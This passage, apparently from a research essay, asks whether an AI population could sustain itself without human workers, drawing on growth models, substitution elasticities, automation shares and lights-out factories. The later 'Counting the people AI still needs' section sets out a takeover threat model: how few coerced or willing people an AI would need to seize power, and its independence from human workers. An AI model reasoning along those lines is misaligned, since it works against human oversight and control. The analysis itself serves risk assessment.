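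The fast calibration would give people less time. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The explosion still takes 40 years from the start of the simulation in 2020, which Jones and Tonetti regard as remarkably slow. It happens because growth speeds up as income rises. If an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its income doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 years, the next takes six, then three, and so on, so any number of doublings fits within 24 years. Jones and Tonetti get about the same figure from a simplified equation, and attribute the longer wait in the full simulation to weak links that machines have yet to take over. Infinite income is impossible, so a real economy would hit some limit that the model leaves out.

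Whether growth explodes in the baseline turns on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output rises by 1%, that pays for more research, which leads to better machines and more automation, and eventually raises income per person by Φ%. When Φ is above 1, the feedback reinforces itself and growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Φ is 0.95 at the pace of private business and 2.06 at the pace of computers. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

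Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Human improvement is 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year (the automation rate), and total output grows by 3% a year. Φ would reach 1 if the automation rate were 1.75% with σ at 0.3, or if σ were about 0.32 with the automation rate at 1.7%. Nobody can measure σ or the automation rate that precisely, especially by asking a chatbot, so the claim that baseline growth stays finite at the historical pace is not robust.

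The model's predictions changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January on the same model, used σ = 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.4 for private business. Its baseline exploded, although the simplified equation put infinite income about 178 years away. In the March version, which used σ = 0.3, the baseline no longer exploded. By May, Jones was showing somewhat faster growth in both calibrations, in slides with the same title as his essay. In every version, growth accelerates slowly at first. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's caution that his perspective is speculative and will probably turn out to be wrong in many respects.

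### Critics of the slow pace

Jones and Tonetti cite other studies whose predictions of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7. GATE, a scenario tool from the research group Epoch AI, and a 2020 survey by Trammell and Korinek both highlight the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates research as well as production.

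Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model has little in it that is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. The model has one stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas Coey expects companies to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back, because that is most profitable. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Finally, Jones and Tonetti hold fixed the parameters that govern how research turns into ideas, although AI may well make scientists better at finding and combining earlier work.

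These are fair criticisms, and the one about directed research matters most for the last human task, since firms have a strong incentive to automate it. A model in which progress reaches all tasks on a fixed schedule will tend to overestimate how long the hardest tasks take to automate. Coey admits, though, that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he does not estimate how much faster growth would be with them.

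Another of his proposals is to add digital workers, AI systems that can do the same tasks as people and whose numbers grow with investment. They would relieve the shortage of human labor and, if they could do every task, end the need for it. He also suggests that people and machines may do the hard tasks together, as when an engineer uses AI to find a fault. Better machines would then raise human output at the bottleneck, so growth would be faster, but people would remain essential for longer.

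McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones speak and disagrees with him mostly about timing. In the fastest scenario, the whole economy improves at the pace of computer chips and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, and McCluskey thinks AI changed the long-term trend too recently to affect them much. Earlier machines each learned one task, while newer systems carry what they learn from one task to another. He expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and thinks the slow calibration implies they will arrive in the 2040s or later.

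McCluskey's main evidence is that AI has quickly caught up with people on tests of cognitive work, along with a few results on robot dexterity. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that this pattern extends to physical tasks. Repairs and thin margins slowed the spread of Lee's delivery robots, and tests of cognitive skill do not measure either problem. McCluskey also says that Jones's model should produce his forecast if given his assumptions. This is plausible, since a faster automation rate raises Φ, but he does not report running the model.

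He also argues that, regardless of the dates, the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labor. This is partly right, since σ would no longer determine whether people were needed. But it would still matter for growth, because energy or land could still hold output down, and a low σ would make those limits tighter.

McCluskey and Jones disagree about when machines will be able to do general labor, which is not the usual disagreement among experts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve.

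### A country's output and an AI population's survival

A perfect forecast of GDP would still leave open whether AI systems needed people. An AI population could do without most of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades. It would have no use for kindergartens or professional sports, and McCluskey makes a similar remark about the tasks that economic growth requires. Rewiring buildings is an exception, since data centers need wiring. So a country could go on depending on teachers and nurses, with growth falling toward 0.5% a year, while its mines, fabs and power stations ran without people.

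The change might barely show in GDP. If making chips and running data centers accounted for 2% of GDP, as software does, automating all of that work with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, not counting what the extra AI did in the rest of the economy.

In the simulation where machines take over every task, Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines have some productivity at every task from the start. The simulated economy could therefore produce something without people in 2020, decades before its last worker lost a job to a machine, so it would already have reached adequacy by Cotra's definition. This is unrealistic, since real machines in 2020 could not run a chip plant at any cost. The assumption does no harm in a model of growth, because firms would not use such poor machines anyway. But it means that the date of the last automated job in the simulation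 shows only when machines became cheaper than people at that job.

The model's figures can still illustrate how productive the machines would have to be. Jones and Tonetti assume that the stock of machinery is worth two and a half years of output, that 5% of it wears out each year and that a fifth of output goes into replacing and adding to it. Replacing what wears out therefore takes 12.5% of a normal year's output. If everyone left and the machines kept investing a fifth of what they made, they would have to produce 62.5% of normal output to keep the stock from shrinking. If they invested everything, since there would be nobody to feed or house, 12.5% would be enough.

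That calculation makes survival look too easy in one respect, because the model has a single good that the economy can consume, turn into machinery or spend on research. Surplus bread in the model could therefore substitute for a lithography machine, whereas a real machine economy would have to make each part it needed. The calculation makes survival look too hard in another respect, because a missing task stops the model's output at once, while a real power station would keep running on its existing parts until one of them failed.

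## How easily machine work can replace the remaining human work

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts changed when they lowered σ, the elasticity of substitution, from 0.5 to 0.3. Output without humans depends on the same number. Suppose machines do 95% of a sector's tasks, people do the other 5%, and all tasks carry equal weight. Then the people leave. Machines take over their tasks but get only a tenth as much done, which is a fallback quality of 0.1, and nothing else changes. If output was 1 before, the CES function gives

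Output without humans = (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The illustrative table gives the result as a share of normal output. It also covers machines that get only a hundredth as much done and a sector with no fallback.

| σ | Fallback of a tenth | Fallback of a hundredth | No fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 17% | 0% |
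| 0.7 | 83% | 53% | 0% |
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

A sector with no fallback stops unless σ exceeds 1. With a poor fallback, output depends on σ across its whole range. If the fallback is machines that work a hundred times more slowly than people, the sector keeps about half its output at σ = 0.7 but little more than a hundredth at σ = 0.1.

Differences of this size could decide whether an AI population survived. In the earlier example, a stack that could replace its equipment five times over with people's help needed a fifth of normal output to keep going. With a fallback of a tenth at the last 5% of tasks, the machines would produce just enough at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.1 their numbers would shrink with each generation of equipment.

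### Estimates for machinery and labor

Economists seldom have data on single tasks, so they mostly estimate how easily capital (machinery and buildings) replaces labor, based on how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital and firms end up using 3% more capital per worker, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.3.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, with 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. When each study is given the same weight, the mean is 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience. Selective publication accounts for much of that mean. Noisy data produce widely scattered estimates, and researchers who expect a positive and statistically significant result tend to publish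 the high ones. Consistent with this, the least precise estimates in the collection were also the largest. Correcting for selective publication lowered the mean to 0.5.

The mean fell to 0.3 when Gechert and colleagues also favored comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and studies that used information on how much capital firms choose at a given cost. They regard comparisons between countries as less reliable because countries differ in many ways that the studies leave out. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.60. It excludes 1, so the product form in Autor's slides, which multiplies labor and computing power together, fits these data badly. But σ values within the interval imply very different outcomes. In the fallback table, a σ near zero would leave 10% of normal output and a σ of 0.6 would leave 78%.

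Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used records of American factories, more than 180,000 in each census year. Wages differ from one local area to another, so they could compare how much capital similar plants used where labor was cheap and where it was expensive. Within a plant, the elasticity was between 0.3 and 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was between 0.5 and 0.7, because customers also respond. When wages rise, plants that use a lot of labor have to charge more, and they lose sales to plants that use less. In its simplest version the formula is

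σ of the sector = (1 − χ) × σ of the plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers react to prices, and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. χ is 0 if all plants use the same mix and 1 if every plant uses only capital or only labor. In American industries, χ averaged about 0.1 in 1987. With χ at 0.1, for example, a plant elasticity of 0.4 and an ε of 2.5 give a sector elasticity of 0.36 + 0.25, or 0.61. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of the substitution in manufacturing to this shift of business between plants.

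### Why tasks may be harder to substitute

Jones and Tonetti cite both of these results, along with Young's 2025 estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, and treat them all as upper bounds for σ between tasks. A bakery whose wages rise can put more machine work and less hand work into each cake, for example by baking a richer sponge and decorating it less. It can also buy a machine that does the decorating. An estimate for capital and labor counts both responses, whereas σ between tasks counts only the first, because it holds fixed the division of jobs between people and machines. The estimate for capital and labor must therefore be larger.

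By that reasoning, if the meta-analysis is right that the figure for capital and labor is 0.3, σ should be below 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's baseline value of 0.3 fits better with the higher estimates from American factories.

The distinction also matters for the fallback table, where fallback quality already reflects machines taking over human jobs. Using a capital-labor estimate for σ there would count that takeover twice and make the sector look more resilient than it is.

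Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence for a low σ. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of income on it as it got cheaper, but its price fell faster than its use grew.

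That is good evidence that σ is below 1, but weak evidence that it is as low as 0.3. In the CES function, an input's share of income is proportional to its quantity relative to output, raised to the power ρ. Suppose computing power has grown a hundredfold relative to output since 2000. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, computing's share of income would have fallen almost to nothing. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.93. A σ of 0.3 could still fit the data if firms kept handing new tasks to computers, which raises the share. Jones and Tonetti's model includes that effect, and something like it must have happened in the late 1990s, when the share rose while computers got cheaper. The estimate of σ therefore depends on how many tasks computers took over, which Jones and Tonetti estimated with a chatbot.

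Other research on information technology gives higher figures. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separates computers, communications equipment and intellectual property such as software from traditional capital. In European data, the elasticity with labor was above 1 for the first group and below 1 for traditional capital. An earlier version, which used data from nine countries for 1996 to 2020, found that the elasticity exceeded 1, rose until 2008 and then fell. These are again estimates for capital and labor, so they can be high simply because computers took over many clerical jobs. But they count against any claim that σ has always been low for every kind of machine.

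*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, treats AI chips as a separate kind of capital and adjusts for their improving quality. It estimates that the American stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in constant dollars. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI capital and a bundle of skilled labor and equipment is 0.89, which makes the two weak complements. AI's weight in production was only about 2.4%. Because the data cover a few years when AI was a small part of the economy, and the bundle mixes workers with machines, we cannot infer from this estimate how well AI would do if the workers were gone and only the equipment remained.

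### Weeks and years

These estimates all depend on how long firms have to adjust. Engineers design a plant for particular proportions of machinery and labor, so a firm that suddenly loses half its staff still has machines designed for the full staff. Given a few years, the firm can order different equipment, redesign the product, or close the plant and expand another.

Gechert and colleagues found that short-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, are about 0.4 lower than long-run estimates. Their best-practice short-run estimate is −0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.15. Standard theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so σ is probably close to zero at first. Output is then limited to what the worst task allows. If the fallback for one task delivers a tenth of that task's normal output, total output also falls to a tenth of normal.

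The wage gaps that Oberfield and Raval compare last for decades, so their elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 applies after firms have had time to adjust. They find that the elasticity would lie between their main estimate and 1 if firms could also develop new technology in response to wages. The estimates therefore rise as firms get more ways to adapt, but in this framework they stay at or below 1, where a missing task still stops production.

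Over time, machines can also move from one job to another, which can matter more than σ. Take 100 equally weighted tasks with one machine on each. The machines do a normal amount of work on 95 tasks and a tenth of that on the five that people used to do. If σ is near zero and the machines can't switch tasks, output is 10% of normal. If they can switch, about 34 of them work on the five hard tasks while the other 66 cover the rest, and output rises to 69%. The next table repeats this calculation for other values of σ.

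| σ | Machines stay where they are | Machines can switch tasks |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 10% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 85% |
| 2 | 93% | 96% |

σ matters much less if machines can switch between tasks, but this requires machines that can do many kinds of work. A lithography tool, for example, can't drive a truck. Today's AI production stack consists mostly of specialized equipment, so the middle column is the better guide to the first weeks or months after people disappeared. A stack with many general-purpose robots would be closer to the right-hand column.

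Two sudden losses of supply also show that inputs are harder to replace within weeks than over longer periods. After the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan, carmakers in other countries cut production because parts from damaged Japanese plants did not arrive and they could not replace them quickly. Extra tires cannot make up for a missing electronic component. Germany lost its Russian pipeline gas in 2022, but it had some months of warning. Economists and industry leaders had argued over whether the loss would cause a manageable recession or something far worse, and much of the argument was about how easily firms could do without the gas. Germany bought gas elsewhere, households and firms used less, and the government did not have to ration it, although chemical makers and other heavy users cut their output.

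The German case is encouraging about substitution in general, but less so about replacing people. When Germany lost its Russian gas, it still had the workers who found other suppliers, built import terminals and worked out which processes could run on oil. An AI population that lost its human workers would lose many of the people who normally find substitutes.

### From few workers to none

All of the estimates come from economies full of workers, whereas the question about self-sufficient AI concerns production without any. Of the sectors that Jones and Tonetti study, agriculture pays the smallest share of its income to labor, and that share was still about a third in 2021. Oberfield and Raval leave out many plants with fewer than five employees, for which the census has no capital data. Their method also could not use a plant with no workers, even if one existed, because it takes the logarithm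 of the ratio of capital costs to labor costs, and that ratio would be infinite.

Extrapolating from the data to that point assumes that σ stays constant throughout, as it does in a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. This assumption is convenient, but real industries need not satisfy it. Growiec and Mućk (2015) derived production functions in which σ changes with the amount of capital per worker and estimated them on postwar US data.

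The elasticity of substitution may not stay constant if a plant needs a minimum crew. Suppose a plant needs one person on site at all times, but can easily replace any others with machines, with an elasticity of 2. If it employs 100 people, a study of how it responds to wages would measure an elasticity of at least 1.98. The CES function with that value predicts that the plant would keep most of its output after everyone left, when it would actually produce nothing.

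A sector's measured elasticity can be misleading in a similar way, even if no plant in it can change its mix of workers and machines. Suppose two such plants make competing products, one with 100 workers and 100 machines, the other with 10 workers and 100 machines. When wages rise by 10%, the first plant has to raise its prices more and loses some of its customers. It shrinks to 80 workers and 80 machines, while the second grows to 12 workers and 120 machines. The sector now uses about 20% more machines per worker, so its measured elasticity is about 1.9, yet both plants would still stop if their workers left. As Oberfield and Raval explain, Houthakker proved a similar result in 1955. He showed that an economy of producers that each use capital and labor in fixed proportions can look, in total, as if the elasticity between capital and labor were 1.

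A high estimate of how easily machines can replace workers in an industry that AI depends on, such as semiconductors, would not show that an AI could do without people. The industry might respond flexibly to wages because orders move between fabs, even if every fab still relied on the same few technicians to repair its lithography machines.

A low estimate of σ doesn't prove that there is a threshold, either. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, yet their simulated economy could produce something without people when machines had some ability at every task. With a low σ, output falls further when machines do a step badly, but it falls to zero only if they can't do some step at all.

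### Measuring σ near complete automation

Better price data alone would not be enough to measure the elasticity, because a 1978 proof cited by Oberfield and Raval shows that it cannot be worked out from the history of an economy's output, inputs and prices. If firms use more machines after wages rise, they may be substituting easily or the machines may have improved, and the records would look the same either way. Oberfield and Raval got around this by using wage differences unrelated to technology. In principle, one could repeat their comparison using only plants with very few workers and check whether the elasticity falls as the crew gets smaller, which would suggest a minimum crew. But the comparison would still not include plants with no workers.

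A more direct way to estimate σ is to disturb production on purpose. Suppose a process has ten equally weighted steps, and the operator slows one of them to half speed. If the steps are strict complements, output falls to 50%. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 64%, at 0.3 to 86%, and at 0.7 to 92%. Repeating the trial with different steps would show whether one value of σ fits them all, which seems unlikely. To measure substitution over weeks as well as hours, the trial would have to last until the stocks of half-finished goods between steps ran down. Until then, output would hardly change and the estimate of σ would be much too high.

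Testing the fallback requires a separate trial in which the people at a step stop working and the machines carry on with whatever they can do. Ideally, people would stop at several steps at once, because a robot that covers for one absent technician may be unable to cover for five. Few firms would give up output to run such a trial for months. Strikes and quarantines sometimes force firms into something similar, though managers usually fill in for the missing staff. A fair trial would have to exclude those managers, on-call engineers and outside repair firms, since they are also human labor, even if nobody counts them as plant workers.

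## Why the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of independence

Independence depends on what would happen to the tasks machines don't do if the people who do them stopped. An automation share only records who does each task today, though a reader could easily take a high one to mean that machines can nearly manage alone. Companies publish these shares and economists estimate them, while trials that take people out of production are rare.

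### Two supply chains at 95%

Two invented supply chains each have 100 equally weighted tasks, of which machines do 95. In the optics chain, people do the other five, aligning the mirrors in a lithography tool, because no machine can. In the carrying chain, people do the other five, carrying boxes from one machine to the next, because they are cheap. Robots that could carry the boxes at half the speed are stored in a warehouse, and the chain's own machines could put them to work within three weeks.

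The optics chain and the carrying chain have the same share of tasks automated. If everyone left, the optics chain would stop for good once its mirrors drifted out of alignment, but the carrying chain would recover to about 92% of normal output (with σ = 0.3).

A chain with a lower share of tasks automated can even be the more independent one. The table uses the same formula and adds two more invented chains.

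| Tasks machines do now | Machines' pace at the remaining tasks | Output without humans |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | zero | 0% |
| 95% (optics) | zero | 0% |
| 95% (carrying) | half | 92% |
| 60% | half | 66% |

A rising share is still useful because it shortens the list of tasks that somebody has to examine. But if firms automate the easy tasks first, most of the tasks with no fallback will remain at the end, so the last few percentage points may be the slowest.

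### How the count changes the answer

The share also depends on how finely someone divides the work. In the laundry example, machines did four of nine tasks, or 44%. If washing, rinsing and spinning count as one task, since one machine does them in one go, the share is two of seven, or 29%.

Machines' share of total costs can fall even if they keep doing the same tasks. Suppose machines do 95 tasks for $1 each and people do five for $10 each. Machines account for $95 of the $145 total, or 66%. If the machines' costs then fall by 90%, they account for $9.50 of $59.50, or 16%, although they still do the same 95 tasks. A similar mismatch appears in real data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 72% in 2000. Over the same period, the share of income going to the owners of machinery and buildings fell from 35% to 33%.

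Measuring the automated share by time has the opposite fault, because slower machines increase it. A robot that takes 40 minutes to do a job adds more automated hours than one that takes 10.

It is also unclear which tasks to include. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee for *Asterisk*, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Somebody has to mine the ores and organize the transport, and the makers of many upstream components have less reason to automate than a chip plant does. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work. That describes how the gap might close but doesn't solve the problem of measuring it.

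The share of tasks automated misleads if it covers the whole economy, because it then includes kindergartens, which an AI population would not need. It also misleads if it covers only chip plants, because it then leaves out the mines and trucks that an AI population would need. Jones and Tonetti's sector figures suggest how much the choice of sectors could matter, since they put recent automation above 85% in computers and electronics but at only about 50% in retail. A company can also raise its share by changing which tasks count as its own. If a chip plant dismisses its repair staff and hires an outside firm to do the same repairs, its automation share goes up even though it depends on people as much as before.

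### How Jones and Tonetti estimated 81%

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks automated in private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to review the literature on each sector instead of hiring research assistants, because they decided that keeping the assistants consistent would be too much work.

They asked the tool for a list of tasks essential to a sector. (The paper's summary of the method mentions 150 tasks, but the prompt it prints, for car making, asks for 100.) They then asked it to use reputable empirical sources to score each task in one year per decade, from 0% (done by people) to 100% (fully automated). The automation share is the plain average of the scores. Equal weights are correct for their purpose because their model accounts for each task's importance through that task's productivity.

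Three of the instructions make the series a poor guide to independence. One limits it to tasks that people could in principle do. This would exclude printing circuits far finer than any hand could draw, although machines do it and a chip plant is useless without it.

Another rule is that every task must have existed in 1950. Jones and Tonetti mention "repair the computer" as a task that did not always exist, and they treat new ways of working as new procedures for old tasks. A broad task such as maintaining equipment would meet this rule, but the newer trades within it would not be listed separately, and people still do much of the work in those trades. So the 81% mostly measures how far machines have taken over work that already existed in 1950.

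Scores for partly automated tasks are also ambiguous, because the tool is prompted to allow for the fraction of producers that have automated a task. (The car-making prompt uses the word "farms" for producers, evidently left over from the agriculture version.) A score of 50% could mean that half the plants need nobody for the task, in which case a working fallback exists and the other plants could copy it. It could also mean that every plant has automated the easy half of the task and needs a person for the rest.

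Jones and Tonetti acknowledge the weakness of their method, calling it a "heroic measurement". They have not yet repeated the queries to see how much the answers vary, so they give no margin of error. They do test what happens if the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported. Their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in private business, and turns negative for software. This sensitivity is serious for a study of growth but matters less for independence, because even an accurate figure of 81% would not identify which of the other 19% of tasks a machine could do.

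### From tasks to jobs

A high share of tasks also translates into a much lower share of jobs. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, count a job as fully automated only when machines do all of its core tasks. If machines do a share β of all tasks, and a job has k core tasks drawn independently from the whole range, then

Probability that the job is fully automated = β^k

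If 95% of tasks are automated, and each task's automation is independent of the others, a job with 20 core tasks has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of being fully automated. The other 64% of such jobs still need a person.

| Tasks automated | Jobs still needing a person, 5 core tasks | 20 core tasks | 50 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
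| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

When nearly all tasks are automated, the share of jobs that still need a person is roughly the average number of core tasks per job multiplied by the share of tasks not yet automated. If 99% of tasks are automated and each job has 20 core tasks, this estimate is 20%, and the exact figure is 18%.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes tasks are independent, when hard tasks tend to occur in the same jobs. A repair technician's job may consist almost entirely of them. If 95% of tasks were automated and every job had 20 tasks, the share of jobs that still needed a person could be anywhere from 5%, if the remaining tasks were all in the same jobs, to 100%, if each job had one. Firms can also regroup tasks, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, so the formula describes jobs as they are now and is a poor guide to how many people a reorganized industry would employ.

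Edhan and Hellman mainly study a different kind of independence. They ask when income from machines and AI generates enough savings to pay for further automation without workers' savings. This can happen while people still do essential work, and it can fail to happen even when machines do nearly all the work. Their production function also treats human and artificial labor as substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Output would therefore continue without people as long as machines did some of the tasks, even though the paper calls the tasks left to people "human-essential".

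### What AI companies report about themselves

In June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code had by then become the constraint. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the slower parts allow. If writing code had taken half of an engineer's time, doing it instantly would at most double the engineer's output, whatever share of the code came from Claude.

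Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind that figure, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September Anthropic published an index of such evidence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

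The automation share for August 2026 depends on which levels of that scale count as automated. It is over 90% if AL3 counts, 26% if only AL4 and above count, and zero if only AL5 counts. News reports immediately blurred these levels. Mint reported that AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, whereas Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that it collaborated in about 90%. Ghaffary's headline also changed "leads" to "drives" and left out the supervisor. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says in its post on the index that its own models made the ratings.

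Measuring the share by hours gives a different picture. An Anthropic study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that Anthropic's AI agents had worked more hours than its employees since March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, which would make the agents' share of hours 86%. But these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, they contain only 1.2 hours of work, and the agents' share falls to 55%. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

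The waiting time, like the two supply chains, is ambiguous evidence of dependence. Some agents may be waiting for a decision they could not make themselves, while others may be waiting only for permission and could carry on without it if the rules allowed. Letting some agents continue without an answer in a sealed test environment, and checking the quality of their results, would help distinguish the two cases.

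Outside reviewers have found smaller gains than staff report. METR's November review of Anthropic found a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR had already warned, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that such surveys seldom give well-calibrated answers, and that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The November review's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details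 would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

All of these figures cover research and programming at Anthropic. They leave out the fabs, mines and power stations that its models depend on, and even a share of 100% at Anthropic would not directly change the work done there.

### Counting the people AI still needs

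Cotra wants a map of the steps in the stack that people still do, which could be used to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. Even 80 million would be only about 1% of the world's population, so nearly everyone could die without stopping the AIs, provided the right people survived.

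Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people would still be needed. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people doing odd jobs around them. Lee thinks thousands is too few because the odd jobs are scattered. People climb poles to replace fiber-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

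A site can automate almost all of its work and still need staff around the clock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site used to employ 50 people and machines now do 99% of the work by time. The remaining work adds up to half a full-time job. But if it can come up at any hour, someone must always be there, and covering every hour of the week takes about five people. The headcount has fallen by only 90%, and it would still be five at 99.9% automation. Twenty thousand such sites would need 100,000 people, who would spend most of their shifts waiting.

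Fewer people are needed if the work can wait. If each site could run for a month without help and a visit took two days including travel, one crew could look after 15 sites. The headcount therefore depends on how long equipment can run unattended, as well as on what robots can do.

Cotra cares how many people an AI needs because she thinks that once it needs only a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for it to seize power.

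An AI's independence depends on how many people could replace the workers it needs, as well as on how many workers it needs. If any 1,000 adults would do, an AI would need about one willing adult in every five million. If the 1,000 had to come from 2,000 specialists, it would need half of them, and a few refusals could leave essential steps undone. Cotra and Lee discussed a case closer to the first, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he expects it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Those people would still do the physical tasks by hand, so the share of tasks automated might hardly change while the pool of possible replacements grew from a few thousand specialists to most of humanity.

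Any such count also depends on which tasks are included. An AI that needs human technicians for more than a few months also needs the people who provide their food, housing and medicine.

### Fallback quality and time until failure

A map of the stack would be more useful if it also recorded the fallback quality and the time until failure for each step that people do. Fallback quality includes how long the machine would take to start work. Time until failure is how long production could continue with nobody doing the step. In the carrying chain, the robots need three weeks to start. If the machines have a month's worth of parts beside them, output never stops. If they have a week's worth, the chain stops for two weeks and recovers only if the machines can restart it by themselves. The optics chain might run normally for half a year before its mirrors drifted too far, so anyone who watched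 it for a month would think it independent.

One could use such a map to count the steps that have no fallback, or whose fallback would arrive too late to prevent a permanent stop. This count can change independently of the automation share. A firm that replaced all its box carriers with robots would raise the share without changing the count. An engineer who built a machine that could align the mirrors, slowly and at ten times the cost of a technician, would reduce the count by one, but the share would stay the same because nobody would buy the machine.

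## Factories that run without workers on the floor, and the people they still need

Some factories already run for hours or days with nobody on the production floor. Manufacturers call them lights-out factories because machines can work in the dark. They are the closest thing in industry today to a test of whether machines can carry on without people, although the workers usually return after the weekend.

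### FANUC's robot plants

The best-known case is a plant near Mount Fuji where robots made other robots. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, opened it in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle (2004) write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the plant ran one or two of its three daily shifts with nobody present, and that FANUC planned to start with only 100 supervisors. The plant failed economically and FANUC eventually shut it, then revived the idea in 1998.

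*Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes a later FANUC system designed to run unattended for 720 hours, or thirty days. FANUC now makes the more modest claim, in *Introduction of Factories*, that its parts-machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. The same document describes several assembly plants where workers still put heavy units together alongside robots. The company makes about 8,000 robots a month, according to IFR, the robot industry's trade federation.

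These factories still have a few staff. In *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future*, Tilley counted four workers per shift supervising one FANUC plant. GE described a visit during which a crowd of customers stopped watching the machines to stare at the one worker in sight, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment.

An executive at FANUC's American branch told Design World that the company turns off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, an account of a parts plant that opened in 2018, describes sensors that track temperature and humidity there, partly to prevent heatstroke. The executive may have meant other buildings, but the concern about heatstroke suggests that people still work in this one.

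### Shavers, phones and controllers

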